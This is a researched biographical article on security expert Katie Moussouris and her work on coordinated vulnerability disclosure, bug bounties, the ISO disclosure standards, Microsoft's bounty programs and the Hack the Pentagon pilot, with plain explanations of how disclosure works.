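# Katie Moussouris: her career from Microsoft and HackerOne to Luta Security

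## Who is Katie Moussouris, and how did she come to work on software flaws?

Katie Moussouris is an American computer security specialist who has spent most of her career working on what should happen when someone outside an organisation finds a dangerous flaw in its software. According to the biography that the U.S. Congress published for her May 2021 testimony, she created Microsoft's first program for paying outsiders who find such flaws, led the launch of a similar program at the US Department of Defense, and co-wrote two international standards on receiving and handling reports of flaws. She now runs her own firm, Luta Security, which sets up and manages such programs. Her speaker biography at LABScon (2026), a security conference, adds AI to the subjects on which she advises companies and governments.

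### How a flaw gets from finder to patch

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and attackers can use some of them to harm the people who use it. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability, and the code or method that takes advantage of it an exploit. The person who discovers a vulnerability is the finder, who may be a professional researcher or a customer who found it by accident.

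Suppose a parking company sends its customers receipts by web link. A driver notices that the address of her receipt ends in 20417. She changes the number to 20418 and sees a stranger's receipt, with his name and number plate. She writes to the company, where someone does triage, which means working out whether the problem is real, whether the company already knows about it and how much harm it could do. A programmer then writes a patch, a correction that makes the site check who is asking for a receipt, and the company puts it into use. The driver and the company tell the public only after that. Reporting a flaw privately and publishing it once a fix is ready is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

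Disclosure gets harder when the parking company did not write the faulty code. If it bought its receipt software from a supplier that also sells to forty other firms, they may all need to make repairs at the same time (multiparty disclosure), and everyone who knows about the flaw has to keep quiet during an embargo, which lasts until an agreed date.

The driver could also skip this and post her discovery online the same evening, which hackers call full disclosure. That warns the other customers, but it also tells thieves how to read their receipts. In the 1990s finders often did it anyway. Members of the L0pht, a Boston hacker group, told Fisher (2018), in *Microsoft Was Freaking Out*, that vendors at first did nothing about the flaws they reported. Then one member, Christien Rioux, published a working exploit for Microsoft's Internet Explorer 4. Microsoft wrote to the group and offered to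 fix flaws and release patches if the group sent it the details first and waited for the patch before publishing. Chris Wysopal, another member, remembers this as the first case of coordinated disclosure. His claim is hard to check, but the episode does show why the practice suited both sides, since the vendor got time to fix the flaw and the finder could still publish after the repair.

Our driver also has a legal problem, because she looked at a record the company never meant her to see. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, which can include the software inside a car or a phone. Neither law clearly distinguished criminals from customers reporting a flaw, so a company that disliked a report could respond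 with a lawyer's letter. In a 2012 conference talk, *How to Get Along With Vendors Without Really Trying*, Moussouris warned researchers that the limits on their work were getting harder to track and that the laws seemed to be getting stricter, especially around online services. The copyright law later gained a temporary exemption for security research. In The Hill's *Q&A with Katie Moussouris, cybersecurity professional*, she urged Congress to copy that exemption's wording into a pending bill on internet-connected devices, since officials had already vetted it.

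A company can spare people who find flaws much of this worry by publishing a vulnerability disclosure program, or VDP. The parking company puts up a page with an address for reports and a list of what outsiders may test, and it usually promises not to sue anyone who follows the rules. The driver reports the flaw and receives thanks but no money.

A bug bounty adds set payments for reporting flaws. The company might offer $500 for any flaw that exposes customer records, and within a day a few hundred strangers might be typing numbers into receipt links to find one. The company typically pays only the first person to report a flaw, though its staff still have to read all the other reports.

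For a penetration test, the company hires two specialists, who spend two weeks attacking the systems named in their contract and then hand over a private report. The company pays them whether or not they try 20418.

Moussouris has argued for years that companies start bug bounty programs too early. In June 2021 she said in The Record's *Katie Moussouris on bug bounties, gender equity* that a firm that cannot already find and fix its own bugs quickly will only make more work for an overstretched security team by inviting hackers in. She also told The Hill that, in a market survey of the 2,000 large companies on a Forbes list, 96 percent gave outsiders no way to report a vulnerability. She suspected that these companies feared they could not handle the reports they would receive.

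### From a Commodore 64 to the networks of MIT

Moussouris taught herself to program in BASIC, a simple programming language, on a Commodore 64 home computer she got at eight. It came with a manual and one game. Her family could not afford more games, so she wrote one herself, she told Dallaway in *Profile Interview* (2020). At high school in Arlington, Massachusetts, she joined the computer team and took part in competitions, according to SC Media's *2014 Women in IT Security* (2014).

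She learned about hacking through The Works, a Boston bulletin board she joined at about 15. Bulletin boards were computers that people dialled into by telephone to swap messages and files. She met the hackers who would form the L0pht there, first online and then at the board's public gatherings. Some members were not very welcoming, which she put down to social awkwardness, but she recalled in Decipher's *An Oral History of the L0pht* that she kept showing up.

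Moussouris told Fisher that government and law enforcement officials visited the L0pht to see its equipment. Until then, they had assumed that most attackers could not afford to look for security holes, but the L0pht had pulled much of its hardware out of other people's rubbish. If hobbyists could study expensive systems that way, anyone could, so the officials had to reconsider who might find a flaw.

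Moussouris studied molecular biology and mathematics at Simmons College in Boston. She also worked as a lab assistant on the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA, at the Whitehead Institute, an MIT-linked research centre. According to SC Media, she did the genome work after her studies, but other accounts say she did both at once. At the Whitehead she moved from lab work to running the computers. After three years she became systems administrator of MIT's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics, where she helped design the computer system for a laboratory due to open in 2000. She did similar work at Harvard's engineering school in the same period.

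Systems administrators have to install vendors' patches on machines that other people need for their work that day, knowing that a patch can break something. Moussouris told The Record in 2021 that her years as an administrator let her "empathize with enterprise systems administrators and developers". She had been responsible for defending a whole network, which she said had taught her about the trade-offs that defenders make. This experience probably also explains why her advice to companies so often starts with their capacity to fix flaws.

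### Turbolinux: the vendor's side

She then moved to California to work for Turbolinux, one of several companies that sold versions of the free operating system Linux. Later accounts, including her own, call her a Linux developer. Her emails from 2000 carry the titles "Software Engineer" and "Security Tzarina". The second was presumably a joke, but it fit her job, because she started the company's security response program. Moussouris (2007) wrote in *BlueHat*, a post on a Microsoft blog, that she had done this for an unnamed operating-system company and that "There were penguins involved", a reference to the Linux mascot.

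Some of her security notices survive in mailing-list archives and show what her work involved. In *PAM and usermode TLSA2000009-1*, dated 14 April 2000, Moussouris (2000) told Turbolinux customers to update two packages. A helper program that ran with full administrator powers could be tricked into loading any file on the disk, so someone with an ordinary account could make it load their own file and take over the machine. She credited the finder, Rioux of the L0pht, by his handle and let him explain the flaw ("Nobody says it like Dildog"). The notice listed the commands for installing the fix. It also gave an address for reporting other vulnerabilities, which is the minimum a VDP now offers.

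Rioux had published the flaw on 4 January, so it had been public for 101 days when her notice went out. On 29 May, a research team at the security company Network Associates published a flaw in the screen-locking program xlockmore that let local users view the protected password file. Moussouris dated her *TurboLinux Security Announcement* (2000) that same evening and sent it to customers the next day. The two cases show the range of delay that customers at the time might face, but they are too few to prove that her program had got faster, and one repair may have been much easier than the other.

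In between, Moussouris assessed an exploit for kscd, a program for playing CDs. A researcher named Sebastian had posted it after testing it on a rival version of Linux. Moussouris read the comments in his code and saw that the attack needed kscd to have special access to the disk, which it did not have when Turbolinux installed it. In her reply, *Re: kscd vulnerability* (2000), she told the list that the exploit did not work against version 6.0.4 or earlier. The flaw was real, but her customers did not need to install a fix, and telling them so required knowing the product well.

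### @stake: breaking in for a living

She next became a penetration tester at @stake, a security consultancy that had absorbed the L0pht in 2000. She explained the move to The Hill by saying, "I can write code, but I'm way better at breaking it."

The L0pht's members had already shown what the work involved before the @stake deal, when they negotiated with another possible buyer, Cambridge Technology Partners, and offered to test its security so that it would know what it was getting. By their account in Decipher's *Nothing's Going to Last Forever* (2025), a reissue of a 2018 oral history, they got into the executives' voicemail by trying passwords such as 1234, then listened to the other side discuss what it was willing to pay. The company never spoke to them again. The same acts would have been a crime if the company had not signed an agreement allowing the test.

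The date on which Moussouris joined is a little uncertain. She had gone to @stake's West Coast launch party in 2000, but she recalled to Decipher that Wysopal invited her only in "2001, 2002", and other accounts settle on 2002. She missed talking with friends about tools and techniques, she said, and so she accepted. The length of her testing career is harder to pin down. She told The Hill that she did the work for about seven years before joining Microsoft, which she did in 2007. Counting from 2002 gives five at most, so the figure holds only if she includes earlier work. SC Media credits her with dozens of penetration tests, code audits and design reviews for major companies. (The same profile treats "@stake" as a name she once went by. It was her employer.)

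Some hackers thought that the L0pht had sold out. Looking back, Moussouris told Decipher that it was a trade-off. She said one could grieve for the lost purity of the craft and still see how many people now earned a living from it, first through penetration testing and then through bug bounties.

### Symantec: letting researchers publish

Symantec, best known for its antivirus software, bought @stake in October 2004, and Moussouris joined the company through the acquisition. She founded and ran Symantec Vulnerability Research, a program through which staff reported and then published flaws they had found in other companies' products. Several sources agree on her role, including HITB's *Symantec vulnerability research founder joins Microsoft* (2007). She has also said that she wrote Symantec's disclosure policy.

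Some accounts also call it the first program that allowed Symantec's researchers to publish their findings. This may well be true, but the evidence is thin. The claim has been traced to the profile in SC Media, which names her as the founder but doesn't mention earlier rules on publication.

The program's advisories are still online, so how it worked is easier to establish. *Vulnerability in Graphics Rendering Engine Could Allow Remote Code Execution* (Ferrie, 2006) described a flaw in how some older versions of Windows displayed pictures. To decide how much memory a picture needed, Windows added up some numbers in the file and multiplied the total by six, without checking whether the result fitted into 32 bits. A doctored picture could push the result past that limit, making it wrap round to a small number, like a car's mileage counter passing its last digit. Windows then set aside too little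 memory and the picture's data overflowed into the memory beside it, which an attacker could exploit to run commands simply by getting the victim to view the picture on a web page.

Symantec first published the advisory on 13 June 2006, without details. The full version followed on 13 July, by which time Peter Ferrie could point readers to Microsoft's patch. The month in between presumably gave people time to install it before attackers could read how the flaw worked. Ferrie's name and work address appeared at the top. Such credit matters because a researcher whose employer keeps every finding secret has little to show for the work, and the L0pht had made its reputation with signed advisories. Symantec's rules gave its staff credit and gave Microsoft time, much the same bargain Microsoft had once offered the L0pht by email.

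By May 2007, Moussouris had handled software flaws for a vendor, hunted for them as a hired tester and run a program that reported them to other companies. That month she left for Microsoft, where she became a security strategist in the unit that receives reports of flaws in the company's own products.

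## What did she build at Microsoft between 2007 and 2014?

By the time Moussouris joined Microsoft in May 2007, the company had been trying to build good relations with hackers for years. It threw a party for them at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, and in 2005 it had started inviting some of them to its headquarters for its own conference, BlueHat. Microsoft had been less friendly before then. Moussouris says every vendor goes through "five stages of vulnerability response grief". In the first, she explained in O'Reilly's *Katie Moussouris on procuring and processing bug reports*, the company tells the finder there is no bug. In the last, acceptance, it works with the people who send reports. Microsoft had to go through these stages in the early 2000s, she wrote in Microsoft's *Heart of Blue Gold* (2013). When she joined, though, it still mostly waited for reports about its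 own products and did not pay for them.

### Looking for flaws in other companies' products

Moussouris started Microsoft Vulnerability Research (MSVR), which Microsoft announced at Black Hat in August 2008. Its staff would look for flaws in the programs from other companies that Windows customers used most, such as Adobe Reader. A flaw in any of these programs can let an attacker into the computer, but Microsoft's staff used to find such flaws more or less by chance, according to SC Media's *Black Hat Microsoft to work with third parties over vulns*. Moussouris had already run a similar program at Symantec for reporting flaws to other vendors.

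This gave Microsoft two new jobs. As a finder, it had to report flaws privately to other vendors, some of them competitors, and help them prepare a fix. It also became a coordinator when several companies had to act together.

*Threats in a Blender, and Other Raisons d'être* (Moussouris, 2008) gives an example of coordination. Researchers had reported minor flaws to Microsoft and to an unnamed company, and neither company was much worried. Then the researcher who had written to Microsoft realised that an attacker could combine the flaws to run code on a stranger's computer. Neither company could judge the danger from its own product alone. MSVR brought together the finders and both companies' engineers and press officers.

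In April 2011 Microsoft published the program's first advisories, along with an updated disclosure policy. The advisories covered a flaw in Google's Chrome browser and another that affected both Chrome and Opera. Both browsers competed with Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so their makers had reason to want fixed rules. Moussouris told eWeek in *Microsoft to Disclose Third Party Vulnerabilities* that Microsoft would normally keep quiet until the other vendor had a fix, but would work with the vendor on an earlier public warning if attackers were already using the flaw. She has said that she wrote Microsoft's first formal disclosure policy. In 2026, TweakTown reported, she criticised the company's threat to prosecute over uncoordinated disclosure, saying it would make researchers trust Microsoft less.

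### The DNS flaw of 2008

A much larger case was under way before Microsoft announced MSVR. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky had found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer.

When you type in your bank's name, your internet provider's DNS server looks up the address on other servers and stores the answer for a while. A forger can try to reply first with a false address, but the reply must carry the same identification number as the query, out of only 65,536 possible numbers. A forger who guessed wrong used to face a long wait, because the server had stored the true answer. Kaminsky saw that the forger could ask about names that did not exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com, and get a new guess each time. A false reply that got through could also redirect traffic for all of example.com, sending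 everyone who relied on that server to the forger's machine.

The flaw came from the way DNS worked, so many vendors' products shared it. If one vendor had patched first, attackers could have compared its old and new software to find the flaw, then used it against other vendors' customers.

Moussouris recalled in *PHP2Shell* (2026), an article about a later case, that Kaminsky asked her to help gather the people he needed. Zot O'Connor, a program manager, wrote on a Microsoft blog that he was in a group that met on the company's campus in March 2008 because of the flaw. When Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, a leading DNS engineer, about the flaw, Vixie told him never to mention it on an unencrypted phone line again.

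The vendors released their patches together in July. The main change was to send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of the numbered channels a computer uses for its connections. A forger now had to guess both the port and the identification number, which raised the number of combinations from 65,536 to well over a hundred million. This change also helped hide the flaw, because anyone studying the patch could see that forging replies had become harder but not how the trick with non-existent names worked.

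Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public until people had time to install the patches. Thirteen days after the release, the security company Matasano accidentally published a blog post revealing the details. Customers who had not yet installed the patches were exposed to anyone who could follow the explanation.

Moussouris wrote in 2026 that the DNS case marked the official start of MSVR. In August 2008, however, she presented the combined flaws as the first joint case and did not mention DNS. The campus meeting came five months before the announcement, so both cases may have shaped the program. By her own account, her part in the DNS case was to help bring people together. Kaminsky found the flaw, and the vendors' engineers fixed it.

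### Why Microsoft would not pay

MSVR also made her next project harder. In Duo's *Uprising in the Valley*, an oral history of bug bounties, Moussouris recalled that Microsoft let a man speak to the press about MSVR, although it was her program and she was a trained spokesperson. When asked whether the company would start paying for bugs, he said it never would as long as he worked there, which left her arguing against a public promise by an executive above her. She dated his remark to 2008 in the oral history, but to about 2010 in Luta Security's *Celebrating 10 Years of Microsoft's Bug Bounties* (2023).

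Microsoft also had a reasonable objection to paying for reports, because it already received them for free. Researchers were sending it several hundred thousand a year. Others sold their findings to brokers such as the Zero Day Initiative, which used them to protect its own customers and passed them on to Microsoft at no charge.

Moussouris's first argument was about cost. She calculated that at $5,000 a bug, Microsoft could cover Windows, Office and Internet Explorer, going back three versions of each, for less than $1.9 million, which was less than it cost to make and test a single emergency patch. But $1.9 million buys at most 380 bugs at that price, so her estimate holds only if very few of the several hundred thousand reports would have earned a reward. The comparison also did not answer the objection, because Microsoft was paying nothing for the reports it had.

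The brokers' deadline did sway her superiors. The Zero Day Initiative kept a flaw private for 120 days and then published it, whether or not Microsoft was ready. Her superiors told her they would start paying for bugs when she could show that more were arriving through brokers with deadlines than directly from researchers. She needed at least two years of data to prove a trend. A friend who had started Google's bounty program told her he had needed only a short blog post and a first budget.

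### A prize for defences

While she collected the figures, Moussouris got Microsoft used to paying hackers through the BlueHat Prize, which opened in August 2011. It offered money for new ways of blocking attacks, not for bug reports.

Her colleagues asked why the top prize had to be $200,000 instead of $100,000. She pointed out that the marketing department spent between $100,000 and $200,000 on the Black Hat party, and asked whether a night of drinking was worth more to Microsoft than a new defence for all of Windows. They agreed to $200,000.

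All three finalists tackled return-oriented programming, an attack that strings together short pieces of harmless code already on the computer. Attackers used it because Windows prevented instructions from running in parts of memory meant for data, so they could not simply bring in their own code. The winner, Columbia University doctoral student Vasilis Pappas, wrote a program called kBouncer. It used a feature of Intel processors that records recent jumps between pieces of code, and checked that record for abnormal jumps.

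Microsoft's engineers judged the 20 entries on how practical they were (30 percent), how hard they would be for an attacker to bypass (30 percent) and how much difference they would make (40 percent), according to Microsoft (2012). Pappas received $200,000 in July 2012. Ivan Fratric won $50,000, and Jared DeMott, who had expected only a software subscription, won $10,000. All three also received a subscription worth $10,000. The winners kept the rights to their work and gave Microsoft a licence to use it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft announces finalists of BlueHat Prize*. By the time of the ceremony, Microsoft had built some of the finalists' ideas into a test version of a security toolkit for Windows.

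Some at Microsoft hoped that the prize would turn attackers into defenders. Moussouris told Duo that she had let them keep this "funny idea" without believing it. She thought people who enjoy breaking defences would mostly go on to break the next ones. But the contest could still find a few people who were good at both attack and defence, whom Microsoft had trouble hiring.

### The three bounties of June 2013

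By 2013 Moussouris could show that brokers were sending Microsoft more Internet Explorer bugs than researchers were directly. The company announced three bounties on 19 June and opened them a week later.

| Program | Maximum reward | What an entry had to contain | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation Bypass Bounty | $100,000 | A new way round the defences of Windows 8.1 Preview, with a paper and a working exploit | From 26 June 2013, with no end date |
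| BlueHat Bonus for Defense | $50,000 extra | A practical defence against a technique that qualified for the Mitigation Bypass Bounty | From 26 June 2013, with no end date |
| Internet Explorer 11 Preview Bug Bounty | $11,000, or more in exceptional cases | A serious flaw in the test version of the browser, with proof | 26 June to 26 July 2013 |

Microsoft offered the $100,000 for a method of attack. An entrant had to demonstrate the method on a real flaw, and it had to be reliable and general enough to work on other flaws. Microsoft's *New Bounty Program Details* (2013) gave the example of a technique described by Dionysus Blazakis in 2010, which might have qualified. Browsers translate the scripts on web pages into machine instructions while running them. An attacker could write a script whose instructions took on a different meaning if the processor started reading them in the wrong place.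 The browser itself would then prepare the attack code, in memory from which the processor was allowed to run it.

The browser bounty's reward depended on how much the finder could prove. A flaw that let an attacker run code earned at least $1,100 with a basic demonstration and up to $11,000 with a working exploit. A finder who also wrote a paper on it could get more. Rewards started at $500 for leaks that helped an attacker locate things in memory. Microsoft aimed to answer within two weeks. It refused to pay for anything already reported to it or to a broker, and in *New Bounty Programs One Week In* (2013) it reminded researchers who had asked about their old finds of this rule.

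### Paying when nobody else will

Moussouris explained in Microsoft's *Filling A Gap In the Vulnerability Market* (2013) why the company paid for bugs in an unfinished browser, and only for 30 days. She divided the buyers of flaws by what they meant to do with them. In the "white market", vendors and brokers buy flaws to defend against them. Buyers in the black market generally pay much more. Microsoft did not try to outbid them, a tactic she called "a checkers move". She wanted the people who already sold to the white market to come to Microsoft earlier.

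A researcher who found a flaw in the test version in July could report it to Microsoft for thanks, or say nothing until the finished browser came out and then sell it to a broker. Many brokers did not buy flaws in test software. Waiting was risky because someone else might report the flaw first, but Moussouris's data suggested that more and more researchers were waiting. Microsoft then learned of the flaw only after customers had the browser on their computers, and it had to send them all a patch.

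A bounty in July changes that. Microsoft has few rival buyers then, so its offer only has to be more attractive than the chance of a sale in the autumn, and its programmers can fix the flaw before most customers install the browser. Once the brokers are buying, the same $11,000 is less attractive to the finder and the flaw is more trouble for Microsoft to fix.

The case for the $100,000 bounty was different because a new method of attack can work with many separate flaws. Blocking that method can protect customers even from flaws that nobody has found yet. Microsoft had been learning about such methods at annual hacking contests or, Moussouris wrote in 2023, from real attacks, and it wanted to learn about them sooner.

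She did not present any of this as a substitute for careful programming. Microsoft still made its largest security investments before releasing its products, and she warned that no company could "pen-test or bounty your way to security".

### What the money bought

In the first two weeks, Microsoft received more reports than in an average month. In the first month of testing Internet Explorer 10, nobody had reported a flaw serious enough for a security bulletin, Moussouris wrote in Microsoft's *Bounty News Update Bountiful Harvest* (2013). In the same period for Internet Explorer 11, Microsoft received several that earned a bounty. In 2023 she put the total at 18 flaws of medium to high severity, for which Microsoft paid less than $28,000. Four of them let an attacker escape the sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer.

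The Hacker News (2013) reported 15 bugs, with $28,000 going to six researchers, so the number is a little uncertain. The comparison also covers only two versions of one browser, and publicity may have contributed to the result. Still, the reports came earlier, as she had predicted, and by her account direct reports again outnumbered those from brokers. Some came from people who had never written to Microsoft. Fratric, who received the first payment, was already known to the company because he had won second prize in the BlueHat contest a year earlier.

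James Forshaw won the first $100,000 award for a new method of attack, and had also earned $9,400 from the browser bounty. Moussouris (2013) reported in October that the programs had paid out more than $128,000. According to later accounts, they had found 18 vulnerabilities and paid over $253,000 by the time she left in May 2014. The 18 appears to be her count for the browser bounty alone. The sum is plausible, since another $100,000 award would have brought the total close to it, but her published figures do not confirm it.

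She also put $100,000 of her budget into the Internet Bug Bounty, a separate program that could reward flaws affecting several companies. Google had begun paying $5,000 for certain Windows flaws because hackers were using them in attacks on Chrome, and she wanted Google to stop paying for Microsoft's bugs. She told colleagues that paying for that kind of flaw directly would "bankrupt us". This is hard to reconcile with her estimate that $1.9 million would cover Windows, Office and Internet Explorer, though she may have been exaggerating to win the argument.

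Her official biographies say she created or led Microsoft's bounty programs, and her announcements and later interviews support this. In the 2013 announcement, she thanked about fifty colleagues by name and wrote that no one could have done it alone.

Most of the growth in Microsoft's bug bounty payments came after Moussouris left. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $63 Million Since Launch of First Bug Bounty Program* reported in November 2023 that the company had paid $60 million of that total in the previous five years, which leaves about $3 million for the first five. The article also says that Microsoft paid "a few hundred dollars" a year at first, but this must be an error, as Forshaw alone received $109,400 in 2013. By November 2023, the company ran 17 programs and had started paying for some bugs that its own staff had already found. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts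 Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* reported that Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, partly because AI had increased the number of reports.

### Two standards for handling reports

At Microsoft, Moussouris also worked on two standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor communicates with people outside the company. Under this standard, the parking company with the leaky receipts should give the driver a way to report the flaw, acknowledge her message and keep in touch with her. Once there is a fix, the company should publish an advisory to tell customers what was wrong and what to do.

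ISO/IEC 30111 covers how a company handles a report internally. Someone must be responsible for the report. Staff check whether the flaw is real, look for its cause and find out whether other products share it. They decide how urgent it is, make, test and release a fix, and then watch for problems with the fix. A company that follows only the first standard may reply politely to the person who reported a flaw but never fix it.

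Neither standard requires a company to pay for reports. Moussouris has said that countries around the world have since written them into law.

She began helping to edit 29147 around 2008, and in 2010 she gave a talk called "Night of the Living ISO Draft on Vulnerability Disclosure". Her official Luta Security biography, *Katie Moussouris*, calls her the co-author of both standards, and in 2023 she called herself coauthor and coeditor. "Co-editor" is probably more exact, because committees produce ISO's standards and the documents don't name authors. ISO usually charges for its standards, but in April 2016 it made 29147 free for everyone, including small companies and individual finders, after a request from Moussouris and Art Manion of the CERT Coordination Center, which helps vendors and finders deal with flaws.

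### The lawsuit and her work on equal pay

In September 2015 Moussouris sued Microsoft, alleging that it paid women in technical jobs less than men and promoted them less often. Microsoft disputed this and told the court that it spent $55 million a year on diversity programs, according to the news report *Microsoft employees lose bid to unite 8,600 women in gender discrimination lawsuit*. In 2018 a judge refused to let her and two other plaintiffs sue on behalf of the women in those jobs, and an appeals court upheld the decision in December 2019. The appeals court held that individual managers had too much discretion for the women's claims to raise a common question (FindLaw, *Moussouris v. Microsoft Corporation*). It also found that Moussouris, as a former manager, had a conflict of interest with some of the women. It did not decide whether Microsoft had discriminated. Moussouris later founded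 the Pay Equity Now Foundation. In 2021 she gave $1 million for a lab at Penn State Law, named after her mother, which planned to start with a legal clinic for gender equity cases.

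## How did she go from HackerOne to the Pentagon and then to her own company?

Moussouris left Microsoft in May 2014 to become chief policy officer of HackerOne, a young San Francisco company that runs bug bounties for other organisations. Alex Rice, one of its founders, had been behind Facebook's bounty program. HackerOne also hosted the Internet Bug Bounty, which she had helped fund while at Microsoft.

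The parking company with the leaky receipts could run a bounty by itself, but it would have to attract hackers, read all their reports and work out how to pay a student in another country. HackerOne does this work for a fee. Many hackers already have accounts on its website, and its staff can triage the reports and pay the finder, though the parking company still has to repair its own software.

Moussouris was responsible for HackerOne's disclosure philosophy and for making the case for security research to companies and lawmakers, according to SecurityWeek's *HackerOne Secures $9 Million, Appoints Katie Moussouris Chief Policy Officer*. In Threatpost's *HackerOne Bug Bounty Platform Lands Top Microsoft Security Expert*, she said she told officials that if they outlawed research, vendors would learn of flaws only when attackers were already using them. She said officials usually didn't understand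 this at first but didn't take much convincing.

She also created the Vulnerability Coordination Maturity Model, a way to assess how well an organisation handles vulnerability reports from outsiders. HackerOne published it in 2015, and it later became one of her own firm's main tools.

### How the Pentagon came to invite hackers

The talks behind Hack the Pentagon began before she joined HackerOne. Moussouris said in The New Inquiry's *Hackers Gonna Hack* that she was still at Microsoft when she was first invited to the Pentagon. She told Duo's oral history, *'Drive It Like You Stole It'*, that she was giving a guest lecture at a Harvard and MIT event when Michael Sulmeyer, a cyber policy official at the Defense Department, asked whether she had ever been to the Pentagon. She hadn't, so he invited her to brief a group there, which included Lisa Wiswell, who later managed the program. For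 several years afterwards, Moussouris visited whenever she was in Washington to answer questions about how a bounty worked.

The officials worried that hackers would accept the invitation, find flaws and keep quiet about them. She answered that criminals were already doing this. The department lacked a legal way for anyone else to report flaws.

Alex Romero had come to the same idea inside the Pentagon. He was in charge of security at the Defense Media Activity, which ran some of the department's public websites. About seven months before the pilot, he asked his lawyers whether he could offer a bounty, and he told Duo that they answered, "Oh, hell no." He got further after Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up the Defense Digital Service, a small team of engineers and data experts, in November 2015. The team won approval for a bounty in January 2016. Wiswell drafted a memo for Carter to sign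 so she could show reluctant colleagues an order from him.

The department announced the pilot on 2 March 2016 and hired HackerOne that month to run it. Pellerin (2016) reported in *DoD Invites Vetted Specialists to 'Hack' the Pentagon* that the department first planned to check every participant's background before letting them start. The rules had softened by the time registration opened on 31 March, according to CHIPS's *"Hack the Pentagon" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2016). Participants had to be "U.S. persons" and could not be on a Treasury list of people and groups tied to crimes such as terrorism and drug trafficking. Only those who submitted a qualifying report faced a criminal background check, which they could refuse by giving up the money.

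Some hackers warned each other that the Pentagon just wanted a list of their names. HackerOne helped as an intermediary, because it arranged the checks and the department did not have to collect personal details itself. Wiswell said in The Christian Science Monitor's *The technologist convincing the Pentagon to love hackers* that her team saw only user names.

### Five websites, 138 flaws

Testing ran from 18 April to 12 May. The department gave participants legal consent to use specific hacking techniques on five public websites: defense.gov, dodlive.mil, dvidshub.net, myafn.net and dimoc.mil. Systems critical to military operations were off limits. Wiswell told Duo that this way around the anti-hacking laws was "essentially hacking a law". She said in FCW's *Lisa J. Wiswell* (2016) that her team spent a long time with lawyers working out what participants could do and, "almost even more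 importantly", what they could not.

The difficult cases came at the edge of the rules. A hacker who finds a login token on one of the five sites can't tell how serious the flaw is without using the token, which might lead into systems outside the program. Moussouris recalled a few participants who wanted to try it anyway. She and others told them they were right about what the token could do but had to stop, and nobody ended up in court.

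The pilot's first report arrived after 13 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016). HackerOne recruited 1,410 participants, who sent in 1,189 reports. Of these, 138 described real flaws that nobody else had reported. The pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers.

That comes to about $1,087 per valid report, including an average reward of roughly $540. Individual rewards ranged from $100 to $15,000, according to Fortune's *Hack the Air Force* (2017). Someone also had to read between eight and nine reports for each valid one.

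In the Belfer Center's *Pentagon's First Bug Bounty Exceeded All Expectations*, Carter wrote that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit. Earlier penetration tests had missed these 138 flaws, according to the US Digital Service's report *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. But the price comparison makes the bounty look somewhat better than it should. The $150,000 was the price of the contract, so it presumably leaves out the lawyers' months of work and the team that stood by to repair the sites, and the $1 million was an estimate for an audit that nobody had ordered.

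Rice told Duo that late in the preparations, HackerOne asked what would happen if someone found a flaw outside the five sites. The Pentagon hadn't planned a vulnerability disclosure program, he said, but HackerOne persuaded it to add one. Romero later said the department's disclosure program had received close to 25,000 reports.

### Who led the launch?

On the website of Luta Security, the company she founded, Moussouris writes that she "led the launch" of Hack the Pentagon, and the biography that Congress published in 2021 uses the same words. Her earlier descriptions were more modest. A 2016 conference biography described her recent work as "helping" the Defense Department start the program. In *Statement of Katie Moussouris*, she told a Senate subcommittee in 2018 that her years of "advising" the department had resulted in the launch.

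Other accounts put Wiswell in charge. FCW reported that she managed the initiative, and The Christian Science Monitor wrote that she had "led the charge". Carter thanked the Defense Digital Service and the Defense Media Activity and described HackerOne as a contractor. He mentioned neither Moussouris nor Wiswell. In *The Best is Yet To Come*, HackerOne's chief executive, Mickos, wrote that the Defense Digital Service had pioneered the program with his company.

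Romero's account is the most useful because he was responsible for the websites and had no obvious reason to exaggerate or minimize her part. He told Duo that his side had used her videos to explain bounties to colleagues and she came to a few of the difficult conversations well prepared. He thought the team had already done much of the groundwork by then, and he gave most of the credit to Wiswell and Charley Snyder, another policy official. In the same oral history, Moussouris called the launch "definitely a group effort" and credited Wiswell with rallying the military's cyber commands.

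Good evidence shows that Moussouris advised the Pentagon for years, worked for the company that ran the pilot, and helped keep hackers within the pilot's rules. It does not support the claim that she "led the launch". If one person led it, it was Wiswell.

### Luta Security

Moussouris founded Luta Security in April 2016, the month the pilot opened, and named it after the island in the Northern Mariana Islands where her mother was born. In his introduction to a podcast interview with her for the security company Pindrop, Mike Yang wrote that the firm would help vendors and hackers "learn to play nice together".

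Her reasons for leaving HackerOne are less clear than the date. The year she left, she told The New Inquiry that hackers would hack regardless, and that the real problem was organisations that did not know what to do with a report. A platform can take in reports for such an organisation, but it can't make the organisation fix anything. A consultant can also advise a client not to start a bounty yet, which is harder for a company that sells bounties. This probably influenced her decision, though that is a guess based on arguments she made later.

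Luta first assesses whether a client is ready. It compares the client's work with the two ISO standards Moussouris helped edit and scores it in five areas under her maturity model. The organisational area covers whether executives are willing to change how the company works. At the parking company, Luta might ask who reads the mailbox for reports and whether a manager would delay a new feature to fix the receipts. Luta then designs a VDP or a bounty, and can also run it.

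Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was an early client. In March 2017 it announced a pilot for receiving reports of flaws in government systems, in which a small group of invited security specialists took part and Luta advised. The full service opened in late 2018, with HackerOne providing the platform, the security firm NCC Group assessing reports and Luta advising on good practice, according to SecurityWeek's *UK's NCSC Adopts HackerOne for Vulnerability Coordination Disclosure*.

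Unlike the parking company, the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, an intelligence agency that sometimes keeps flaws secret for its own use. Someone who found a flaw might therefore fear that GCHQ would exploit it. To address this, the NCSC promised to exempt anything reported through the service from GCHQ's process for deciding which flaws to keep secret.

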